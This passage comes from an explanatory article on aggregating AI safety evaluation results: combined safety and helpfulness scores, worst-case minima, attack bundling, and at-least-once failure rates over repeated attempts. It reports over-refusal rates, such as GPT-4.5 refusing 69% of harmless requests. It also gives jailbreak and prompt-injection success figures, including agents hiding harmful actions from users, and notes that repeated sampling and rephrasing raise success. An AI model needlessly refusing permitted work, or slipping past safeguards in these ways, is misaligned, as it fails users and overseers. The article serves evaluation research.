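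An older example shows how large the effect can be. In the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI (2025) reported two rates for requests that combined text and images. One, *not_unsafe*, is the share of responses without unsafe output, and the other, *not_overrefuse*, is the share of harmless requests that the model complied with. OpenAI published the rates separately. The last three columns combine them:

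| Model | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse | Arithmetic | Harmonic | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.735 | 0.647 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.650 | 0.472 | 0.512 |

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o tie for first on safety alone. Every combined score, including the plain average, ranks o1 first and GPT-4.5 last, because GPT-4.5 refused 69% of the harmless requests. Those requests touched on safety topics, so the 69% does not estimate how often GPT-4.5 refused ordinary users. The models were much closer on text alone, where GPT-4.5 scored 0.71 and o1 scored 0.79.

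The harmonic mean probably owes some of its popularity to the F1 score, a standard measure for classifiers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags). As *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe behaviour by agents, sets out, it simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where TP counts the unsafe items that the classifier flags, FP the safe items that it flags and FN the unsafe items that it misses. The formula reduces to counts because precision and recall have the same numerator. Safety and usefulness rates come from separate sets of prompts and have no count in common, so their harmonic mean has no such reading.

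### Libra-Leaderboard

The distance score in the table comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, who ranked 26 models on safety and capability together. Their safety score draws on 57 datasets and includes tests for overreaction to harmless prompts. With x for safety and y for capability, both from 0 to 1, they considered three formulas:

$$\frac{x+y}{2},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{x^2+y^2}{2}},\qquad 1-\sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2+(1-y)^2}{2}}.$$

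Li and colleagues rejected the simple average because it rewards a gain in one score as much as a gain in both. The second formula, the root mean square of the scores, favours models with uneven scores. It gives 0.72 to a model with scores of 1.0 and 0.2, but 0.70 to a model with 0.7 on both. They chose the third formula, which measures how close a model comes to the ideal point where both scores are 1. It gives the uneven model 0.43 and the balanced one still 0.70.

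The third formula applies the second, the root mean square, to the shortfalls and subtracts the result from one. It therefore limits compensation for the same reason that an exponent of 2 does on failure rates. It needs no small constant, since a score of zero causes no problem in the calculation. A model with scores of 1 and 0 gets 0.29.

### The price inside the formula

Each of these formulas sets an implicit rate for trading one kind of error against another. Suppose a developer changed GPT-4.5 so that its not_unsafe rate fell from 0.99 to 0.80 while its not_overrefuse rate rose from 0.31 to 0.34. The model would give twenty times as many unsafe responses and help with three more harmless requests in every hundred. The harmonic mean would still rise from 0.472 to 0.477 and the distance score from 0.5120 to 0.5124, while the arithmetic mean would fall from 0.65 to 0.57. A formula that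 gives more weight to changes in the weaker score necessarily gives less to changes in the stronger one, which in this case is safety.

Evaluators could instead state how many needless refusals, k, they consider as bad as one unsafe response. People will disagree about k, but they will be able to see what they disagree about. If a model faces equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the right score is an arithmetic mean in which not_unsafe has k times the weight of not_overrefuse. On OpenAI's figures, o1 ranks first if k is below 16, and GPT-4o ranks first if k is above 16.

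*Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) comes close to this by scoring each response separately. It multiplies helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the response is safe and −1 if it isn't, then averages the products. One fully helpful unsafe response therefore cancels one fully helpful safe one, and a refusal scores roughly zero. The penalty for an unsafe response may be far too small for help with weapons and too large for a rude joke, but it is explicit in the formula.

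Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, leave the price to the reader. Their public index covers 18 models and combines a safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100, as

$$s^{\,1-w}\,(100-c)^{w}.$$

This is a weighted geometric mean, and visitors to the website set w with a slider. Capability lowers the score here but raises it on Libra-Leaderboard, because Emmerson and colleagues are rating risk and a capable model can do more damage. The score depends only on safety when w is 0 and only on incapability when w is 1, in which case the weakest model comes first. They found that moving the slider can substantially reorder the models.

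Evaluators might also keep the errors separate. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, does this for needless refusals and unsafe compliance, and argues that any rule for merging such results needs its own justification: "numerical availability alone never licenses aggregation". In practice, though, a buyer still has to pick a model and will weigh the two rates somehow.

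Setting a minimum score for safety settles part of that choice. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a weighted arithmetic mean can always rank one system above another that does better on a critical requirement. It concludes that a combined score may be used to rank systems that already meet the requirement, but shouldn't be used to decide whether they meet it. With a minimum of 0.95 on not_unsafe, all three OpenAI models qualify, and o1 ranks first on usefulness. The altered GPT-4.5 scores 0.80 and is excluded, however helpful it becomes.

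## The worst case over tasks, attacks and models

In the running example, the minimum ranks B first by a wide margin, because A and C both do badly on task 4.

That minimum is taken over tasks, but evaluators also look for the worst case over attacks and over target models. The minimum over tasks or hazard categories is a model's safety score in the category where it does worst. The minimum over attacks is its safety score against whatever attack works best on it. The minimum over target models describes an attack instead of a model, and is the attack's success rate on the model that resists it best. A phrase like "worst-case safety of 60%" is therefore ambiguous until the evaluator names the axis. (For failure rates, the worst case is the maximum.)

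### One attack for all prompts, or the best one for each

Suppose two attacks each succeed on a different half of the prompts. If an evaluator averages each attack's results over the prompts and then takes the higher average, the success rate is 50%. If the evaluator instead takes the most successful attack on each prompt and then averages, the rate is 100%.

The gap can be much larger. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, considers n attacks and n examples, where each attack succeeds on only one example and no two succeed on the same one. The strongest single attack then has a success rate of 1/n, while choosing the best attack for each example always succeeds. With 100 attacks and 100 examples, an evaluator would report 1% using the first method and 100% using the second.

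If y is 1 when attack a succeeds on prompt i and 0 otherwise, then for any set of results

$$\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_{ia}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a y_{ia}.$$

The two sides are equal only if one attack succeeds on every prompt that any of the attacks can break.

The left side describes an attacker who picks one method and uses it on every prompt, while the right side describes one who can try every method on each prompt and keep whatever works. Goodfellow recommends the second calculation, which he calls *attack bundling*, but notes that real attackers may not be able to try every method. A service might ban an account that is obviously experimenting, or the attacker might have too little time. Someone with a private copy of the model can get around a ban by experimenting on the copy.

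Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured the gap on language models. They ran an attack called bijection learning in 36 settings on the same 100 harmful prompts and counted how many prompts succeeded:

| Model | Average over settings | Best single setting | Best setting for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |
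| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |

All three columns rank the models in the same order, but Mistral-7B's results differ widely between them. It resisted 84% of attempts on average and 19% under the best single setting, but it did not resist all 36 attempts on any prompt. Some of the increase in attack success in the last column may come simply from making 36 attempts at each prompt, since repeating even the same attack raises the success rate.

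### An attack's score over several models

Scoring an attack also requires a rule for combining its results across target models. An attack that succeeds on 60% of prompts against each of three models has the same average success rate as one that succeeds on 95%, 80% and 5%. The first attack is far stronger when ranked by the minimum (60% against 5%), but the second is stronger when ranked by the maximum (95% against 60%).

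Evaluators can also combine results across models prompt by prompt. With the best setting for each prompt, bijection learning succeeded on 43 of the 100 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, 85 on Qwen and all 100 on Mistral-7B, an average of 76%. Its success rate on at least one model is 100%, because every prompt worked on Mistral-7B. The published totals only narrow its success rate on all three models to between 28% and 43%. It can't exceed the 43% for Llama, and at least 28 prompts must have worked on both Llama and Qwen, because 43 and 85 add up to 28 more than the 100 prompts.

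The average over the three models matters to an attacker who meets one of them at random. Success on every model matters to someone who has to write a single prompt without knowing which model will receive it. Success on at least one model matters to an attacker who can choose the model, such as a person who wants harmful instructions and can download any of the three. This last score depends heavily on which models are included, since one very weak model is enough to bring it to 100%.

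### What a good worst-case score covers

One successful attack is enough to show, without statistics, that a model can fail, assuming the judge was right. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof". An unsuccessful attack proves much less because, as Goodfellow points out, the tester doesn't know whether a different attack would have fooled the model on the same example. An attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case failure rate, and a safety score is an upper bound on true worst-case safety.

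A test with no failures is still evidence about how often a model fails on similar prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no failures in 520 independent prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. This bound applies to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and extending it to real use requires a further assumption about how real prompts relate to the test prompts.

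A single failure proves that a model can be broken, but it shows little about how often the model breaks. It can even be evidence that failures are rare. If the failure rate had to be either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 would favor the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average.

Adding an attack to the set can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model with a worst-case score of 70% against three attacks may be safer than one with 75% against two. Maple and colleagues also ran PAIR, in nine settings, on two of the models with the same prompts. PAIR's most successful setting worked on 69% of prompts against Mistral-7B and 75% against Qwen3-0.6B. With PAIR alone, Mistral scores 31% and Qwen 25%, so Mistral looks safer. Bijection learning's most successful setting worked on 81% of prompts against Mistral and 52% against Qwen. With both attacks in the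 set, Mistral's worst-case score drops to 19% while Qwen's stays at 25%, so Qwen looks safer.

### How image researchers came to joint accuracy

Researchers dealt with these problems years earlier in work on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. According to Goodfellow, their papers commonly listed a defence's error rate under each attack, sometimes with the maximum in a final column. A long list of weak attacks could make a defence look strong even if one attack broke it completely. He argued that researchers should instead report the error rate with the best attack chosen for each image.

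The people who built a defence still chose which attacks to include. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, warned that no attack is strongest against every model and that running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Croce and Hein (2020) then specified a fixed set in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune, and it counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four.

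They applied it to more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the accuracy fell by more than 10%. These lower accuracies came mostly from using stronger attacks rather than from combining them. For one defence, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 59.54%, and all four together reduced it to 59.53%. Choosing an attack for each prompt mattered far more in Maple and colleagues' tests, where different settings succeeded on different prompts.

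AutoAttack became the de facto standard, according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), and the RobustBench leaderboards use it to measure accuracy. Using the same set of attacks makes scores comparable, but Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimal test. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that a defence can do well against AutoAttack and still fail against stronger attacks. The defence it examines had a claimed accuracy of 72% on a standard set of small images, but the stronger attacks reduced this to 11%.

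### The weakest category

MLCommons used a minimum over categories before it adopted the pooled average described earlier. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) graded each system on seven hazards and took the lowest of those grades as the overall grade. The stated reason was to minimise the risk of overstating a system's safety. Five of the 13 systems were rated high risk overall, although two of them were high risk on only some of the hazards.

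The grades were mostly relative to a reference model, which partly corrected for some hazards having harder prompts than others. The reference gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of prompts on indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% on sex-related crimes. A system with a rate of 1% on both would have a third of the reference's rate on sex-related crimes but more than three times its rate on weapons, so the weapons grade would decide its overall grade. Taking the worst raw rate would have treated the two hazards as equal.

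The hypothetical system with a 0.9% violation rate on eleven hazards and 15% on the twelfth would get an overall grade of Good under the pooled rule that Ghosh and colleagues describe, but Poor under the old rule.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026), an evaluation by the company Aymara, shows how taking a minimum affects the results for a larger set of models. Contreras tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025 on ten domains, from misinformation to self-harm. Aymara's software wrote 25 prompts for each domain and judged the responses. Contreras then removed the prompts that the software had judged inconsistently, which left 226.

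The mean safety score over all models and domains was 73.2%. On misinformation it was 95.7%, but on privacy and impersonation only 24.3%. None of the six models with the highest means, all above 83%, gave safe responses to a majority of the privacy prompts. In fact none of the 20 did, since the best score was 45.5%. Contreras reports each model's lowest domain score alongside its mean, which makes it possible to rank the models both ways:

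| Model | Mean | Rank by mean | Lowest domain | Rank by lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0% | 2 | 31.8% | 4 (tied) |
| GPT 4.1 | 85.5% | 4 | 31.8% | 4 (tied) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 8 | 40.9% | 2 (tied) |
| Mistral Small | 70.3% | 11 | 9.1% | 17 (tied) |
| Grok 3 | 68.7% | 13 | 40.9% | 2 (tied) |

Grok 3 rises from 13th to joint second, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, whose mean is 17 points higher. It is hard to believe that Grok 3 was really the safer model. The privacy domain had only 22 prompts left, and 40.9% and 31.8% correspond to 9 and 7 safe responses out of 22. The standard error of a score like that is about 10 points, so a lead of two responses means very little. (Even for the means, Contreras found no significant difference between any two models after correcting for the number of comparisons.)

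The privacy domain is also among the most debatable. One prompt asks for song lyrics presented as coming from Adele's next album, and Contreras acknowledges that developers may regard some impersonation of public figures as creative or satirical. When the overall score is the minimum across domains, one domain with a strict policy or difficult prompts can determine the ranking. Here the privacy domain capped every model's result at 45.5%, regardless of its results in the other nine domains.

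### Why a measured minimum is too low

Small categories also bias the minimum score downward, even if no prompt is open to dispute. Suppose a model is exactly 0.90 safe in each of 12 categories. With 100 prompts per category, its scores will scatter around 0.90 by chance, with a standard error of 0.03. The lowest of the 12 scores will be about 0.85 on average, while the mean of all 12 has no such bias.

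The bias depends on how the evaluator divides the prompts. If each category were split into two categories of 50 prompts, the expected minimum would fall from 0.85 to 0.81, even though the model and the prompts were the same. A benchmark with many small categories will therefore produce lower minimums than one with a few large ones.

The bias also differs between models. With 100 prompts per task, B's four nearly equal scores would produce an average measured minimum of about 0.84 instead of 0.87. A's would stay at 0.60, because sampling error would almost never push its score on another task below its score on task 4. The minimum therefore most understates the models whose scores are most even across tasks. B's lead over A is large enough that the ranking would hold, but the bias might reverse the order of two closely matched models.

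Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in fairness research, where people often measure inequality between groups as the gap between a model's best and worst group scores. Random error widens this gap, especially when some groups are small. Lum and colleagues also warn against the common practice of estimating the gap's uncertainty by resampling the data, because the resampled gaps contain the original bias and add more noise. Intervals computed this way often missed the true value. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the top score on a leaderboard overstates the winner's ability because the winner was probably lucky as well as good.

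### Confidence bounds, more prompts and fresh tests

Testing a weak category's score on its own can make a chance result look like a real weakness, because the category was picked for its low score. An ordinary one-sided 5% test declares a category worse than 0.90 if it has 16 or more failures in 100. For the model that is 0.90 safe everywhere, at least one of the 12 categories reaches that number in 39% of evaluations. If the evaluator divides the 5% by the number of categories, the threshold rises to 20 failures and false alarms occur in only about 2% of evaluations.

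Medical statisticians face this problem when they look for the group of patients who benefit most from a treatment. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) compares bounds that correct for this search with one that earlier work had called naive. The naive bound is calculated as if the researchers had chosen the group in advance.

An evaluator can show that a model meets a given level of safety in every category without correcting for the number of categories. The evaluator calculates an ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound for each category and reports the lowest. This figure can exceed the true minimum only if the bound for the truly worst category is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the figure can also be well below the true minimum. If the lowest category score is 85 out of 100, for example, the bound is about 0.78,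 even though the model may be 0.90 safe in every category.

Larger categories help with both problems. With 1,000 prompts in each, the number AILuminate uses, the expected minimum for this model rises to about 0.88 and the corresponding lower bound to about 0.87. The prompts do have to be different from each other. Kaur explains that when prompts come in groups of m variants and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of prompts is worth only about

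$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. MLCommons built the 43,090 prompts of version 0.5 from 725 sentence fragments, or about 59 prompts per fragment. If the correlation were 0.1, they would be worth about 6,300 independent prompts.

Another solution is to find the worst category with one set of prompts and measure it again with a fresh set. The second score isn't affected by the chance errors in the first, so for the even model it would average 0.90. But if the first set identified the wrong category, the second score will tend to be higher than the true minimum.

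### garak's compromise

garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for security weaknesses, uses a score that gives priority to failures without depending entirely on one of them. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* sets out the calculation. Each test gets two grades from 1 (awful) to 5 (great), one for the pass rate and one for a Z-score, which compares that rate with other models' results. garak keeps the lower of the two. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades within tier 1 and within tier 2, and combines the two means with tier 1 counting double. Tests in lower tiers don't count.

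Suppose tier 1 has five tests with grades of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and every test in tier 2 has a grade of 5. The harmonic mean for tier 1 is 2.8, and the final score is 3.5. The final score would be 4.5 with arithmetic means and 1 with a minimum. If the failure were in tier 2 instead, and the tiers were the same size, the final score would be 4.3. The harmonic mean has a strong effect here because a grade of 1 is so far below a grade of 5. Its effect is weaker on safety scores near 1. The formula needs no small constant to avoid division by zero, because the grading scale has no zero.

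The compromise still allows some dilution, because adding tests can raise the score, which can't happen with a true minimum. If tier 1 had 15 more tests, all graded 5, the final score after the same failure would be 4.4 instead of 3.5.

Garak's developers expect the score to fall as new versions come out, and they tell users to compare only scores from the same version and configuration. The program prints a checksum with each score, so users can see when two runs are not comparable. The documentation also says that relying on the score instead of reading the full results is a security risk.

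## Counting one success among many attempts

Language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe response on one try can get a harmful one on the next. Repeated attempts will therefore find more failures than a single attempt. This is partly why Mistral-7B withstood 84% of single attempts but failed on every prompt within 36 attempts.

How quickly repeated attempts turn up failures on new prompts depends on how evenly failures are spread across the prompts, which an average doesn't show. Model A's score of 0.60 on task 4 could mean that the same 40 of its 100 prompts always get an unsafe response, or that every prompt gets one 40% of the time. Ten attempts at each prompt would produce at least one failure on 40 prompts in the first case and on about 99 in the second.

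### From one try to K

Let pᵢ be the chance that a single response to prompt i is unsafe. If the responses are independent, the chance that K of them are all safe is (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ, and the chance that at least one is unsafe is whatever remains. The average over N prompts is the at-least-once rate:

$$R_K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

At K = 1, R_K is the one-shot rate, the average of the pᵢ. The chance that all K responses are safe, averaged over prompts, is 1 − R_K, so both measures give the same safety ranking of models.

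The at-least-once rate counts a prompt once, however many of its K responses are unsafe, so failures concentrated on one prompt raise it less than failures spread across several. For a one-shot rate of m, the at-least-once rate ranges from m, when each prompt either always fails or never does, to 1 − (1 − m)ᴷ, when all prompts fail equally often. With m = 2% and K = 100, the range is 2% to 87%.

Many papers call R_K the "top-1" rate, but Chouldechova and colleagues found one well-known jailbreak paper that uses the term for the success rate of the best single attack.

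### Two models that change places

Suppose model X fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model Y fails half the time on 3% of prompts and never on the rest.

| Tries per prompt | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |

Y looks worse than X on one or two tries and better from the third onwards. X's rate climbs towards 100% with more tries, while Y's can never exceed 3% because 97% of its prompts are safe however often someone repeats them.

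The two models would also need different fixes. Trying each prompt five times would expose 97% of Y's weak prompts, which its developer could then work on. X has no weak prompts to find, and a tester would need about 300 tries at any one prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing X fail even once.

### Estimates and false alarms

An evaluator who has already collected n responses per prompt can work out the rate for any K up to n. If c of the n responses are unsafe, the chance that K of them, picked at random, include at least one unsafe response is

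$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

With one unsafe response in ten and K = 5, this gives 50%. Using 0.1 in place of the true pᵢ in the earlier formula gives 41%, and this shortcut produces estimates that are too low on average. Neither calculation is very informative when K is much larger than n, because a prompt with no unsafe responses in ten tries may still produce one up to about a quarter of the time.

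Judge errors are a bigger worry. Suppose a model is perfectly safe, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. Its measured results will match model X's, including the 63% attack success rate at 100 tries. Beyer and colleagues warn that attacks with many tries get this advantage on every query. They want researchers to separate single-trial from many-trial results, allow for the judge's false alarms, and read the flagged responses themselves.

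Missed failures distort at-least-once rates much less than false alarms do. If a prompt produces a failure 10% of the time and the judge catches only half of those failures, it will still detect at least one failure in 100 tries 99.4% of the time. A judge for these rates should therefore raise as few false alarms as possible, even if it misses some harm. The AILuminate judges would be a poor choice because their makers tuned them to miss less harm and accept more false alarms.

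### A comparison of 392 tries with one

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. The Huang team's own method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established method.

Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. Huang's team sampled 392 responses per prompt, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model selected the most harmful-looking response, and the judge classified it as a success or failure. For GCG, the judge evaluated one response per prompt.

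The 0.89 is therefore close to an at-least-once rate with K = 392, where a prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of counting as a success. The 0.31 is a one-shot rate, which could correspond to anything from 0.31 to almost 1 over 392 tries, depending on how the successes are spread across prompts. The two numbers don't show which method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would count GCG as successful if any of 392 candidate prompts from its own search succeeded.

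They also reran the experiment to separate the effect of the settings on the high score from the effect of the counting. They used the same 100 prompts and drew 49 responses to each under every setting. The important setting is *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature zero, a model gives essentially the same response every time, so repeating the prompt achieves nothing.

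On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings, changing noticeably only at the highest temperatures, while the at-least-once rate over 49 tries kept rising with temperature. As the temperature rose, many prompts that had often succeeded did so less often, and others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, but they made the model less like Y and more like X. At the extremes, a one-shot rate of 0.2 gives an at-least-once rate of 20% if a fifth of the prompts always succeed, and over 99.9% if every prompt succeeds a fifth of the time.

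The result is less clear-cut for the smaller 7B model. Its one-shot rate also rose visibly with temperature, so the settings do seem to make a single response from this model more dangerous.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than simply repeating the question. They took 160 prompts from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models with about 50 tries per prompt. Chu's team had tried the unaltered prompts as a baseline, but only once each. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, the baseline was 0.31.

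With 50 tries at a temperature of 2.0, the unaltered prompts reached 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88, give or take 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6. The 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu's team, but Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most responses. Many of the prompts are also barely harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues think only one of the ten on political activities would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if answered. Including such prompts in an evaluation will make any model look unsafe, with or without a jailbreak.

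The evidence here no longer supports the claim that Generation Exploitation is more effective than GCG, but it doesn't show the opposite either. The claim that an elaborate jailbreak beats plain repetition also needs new evidence, with the same judge and the same number of tries for both. But 0.89 is still a bad result for Llama 2. Anyone who runs the model privately can change its settings and ask 392 times, and on Huang's figures they would get what they wanted for about nine prompts in ten. This objection also doesn't apply to the comparisons among Chu's 17 methods, because all had roughly the same number of tries.

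### AI agents at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some developers now publish results at several values of K, mostly for prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

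WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, the rate was still zero after 200 attempts. TechFeed gives figures for two later models on a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic adopted the newer benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached the limit of what the older one could measure.

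The last column below shows the rate to expect if every target were equally weak and the attempts were independent:

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7.2% |
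| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% |

Every measured rate is below the expected one, and the gap is widest where K is large. Either some targets resist far better than others, or many of the attempts were near-copies that failed for the same reason. In both cases, an evaluator could not have calculated the 63% from the 4.7%, so finding the rate at 100 attempts requires making 100 attempts.

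In these figures, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.5 at one attempt and 2.75 at 15, so the order of the models doesn't change. cozypet's *The model regressed. The harness shipped* reports rates at 100 attempts of 6.0% for Opus 4.7, 9.6% for Opus 4.8 and 15.9% for Sonnet 4.6, but without the one-attempt rates we can't tell whether the order of these three depends on the number of attempts.

Comparisons between companies are even harder. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that only Anthropic's gave results for several different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 had a single score for prompt injection, and Google had published no such test for Gemini 3. Readers therefore can't tell from these documents whether models from different companies change rank as the number of attempts grows.

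Success rates also depend on what an evaluator counts as one attempt. In a three-week competition held by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5's rate in the benchmark was 4.7%, about nine times its rate in the competition. The competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user.

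Even a 0.5% success rate per attempt makes at least one success likely over hundreds of attempts. If the attempts had been spread evenly over the models and the 41 scenarios, each model would have faced about 510 in each scenario. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 510 attempts is 92%.

### Harmful outputs too rare for ordinary tests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took K much further. They sent 313 harmful questions to five small open models, with no jailbreak, and collected 10,000 responses to each question. For comparison, they also collected one *greedy* response, in which the model always picks the likeliest next word. The table shows the share of questions with at least one harmful response:

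| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Here the order of the models does change with the number of samples. The 8B Llama model and Qwen tie on the greedy response. With repeated sampling, Llama gives harmful responses to fewer questions than Qwen until about 1,000 samples per question, and to more questions after that. Llama and Phi-4 are only 0.6 points apart on the greedy response but 47 points apart after 10,000 samples. According to Beyer and colleagues, jailbreak research usually relies on greedy responses, even though real chatbots rarely use greedy decoding.

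With so many tries, the judge has to be very accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would find "harm" on 63% of questions from a perfectly safe model. Its false alarms on Olmo must be rarer than that, at least on most questions, because 82% of questions had no flagged response. But a false alarm rate of about 1.3 in 10,000 on Llama's responses could alone produce its 74%, and judges do treat some models' responses differently. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge error could affect their estimates. The rise is probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

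Drawing 10,000 responses to every question is too expensive for routine use, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method based on *importance sampling*. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful responses more often, and they draw their sample from the copy. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it. A response that is a thousand times likelier from the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. If q(x) is the chance that the copy produces response x, p(x) the chance that the original does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

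$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,h(x_j).$$

On average, this estimate equals the original model's true rate, as long as the copy can produce every response that the original can. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model. Its estimates for the rarest failures are also hard to check, because the 10,000 ordinary samples used as the reference contain few or none of them.

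The exact wording of a question can greatly affect the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Qwen's estimated failure rate on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst paraphrase. Someone who rephrases a question after each refusal may therefore be much more likely to succeed than someone who repeats it, so an at-least-once rate for one fixed wording can badly understate the chance of success with a few different wordings.

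### When every answer has to be right

The same arithmetic applies to tests of ability, where success is the good outcome. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q, it has a 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ chance of being right at least once in K tries and a qᴷ chance of being right every time. Counting "at least once" is therefore lenient when testing ability but strict when testing safety, where the counted event is a failure.

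Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, compared the two counts on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, they form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations. In the strict count, a model has to be right consistently, over repeated tries and all the variations in a family.

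The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough. When all four answers had to be correct, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, the score of GPT-6.2 Astra.

These five models tie under the lenient count, but they differ by about two points on a single try and by 12 points under the strict count. The differences are larger among weaker models. In a group of 12 that Kelly and colleagues selected, lenient scores range from 98.5% to 100%, while strict scores range from 18.6% to 92.4%. If a benchmark gave credit for one success in four attempts, a model that is reliable on under a fifth of the families would look almost as good as the best one available.

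Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The test therefore consists of easy questions known to cause trouble, and the percentages don't estimate how often models get easy questions wrong in general. The errors also cluster, with 73% of the wrong answers on visual perception. For a given average, clustering raises the share of families on which a model is always right, just as it raises the share of prompts on which model Y is always safe.

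### Choosing K

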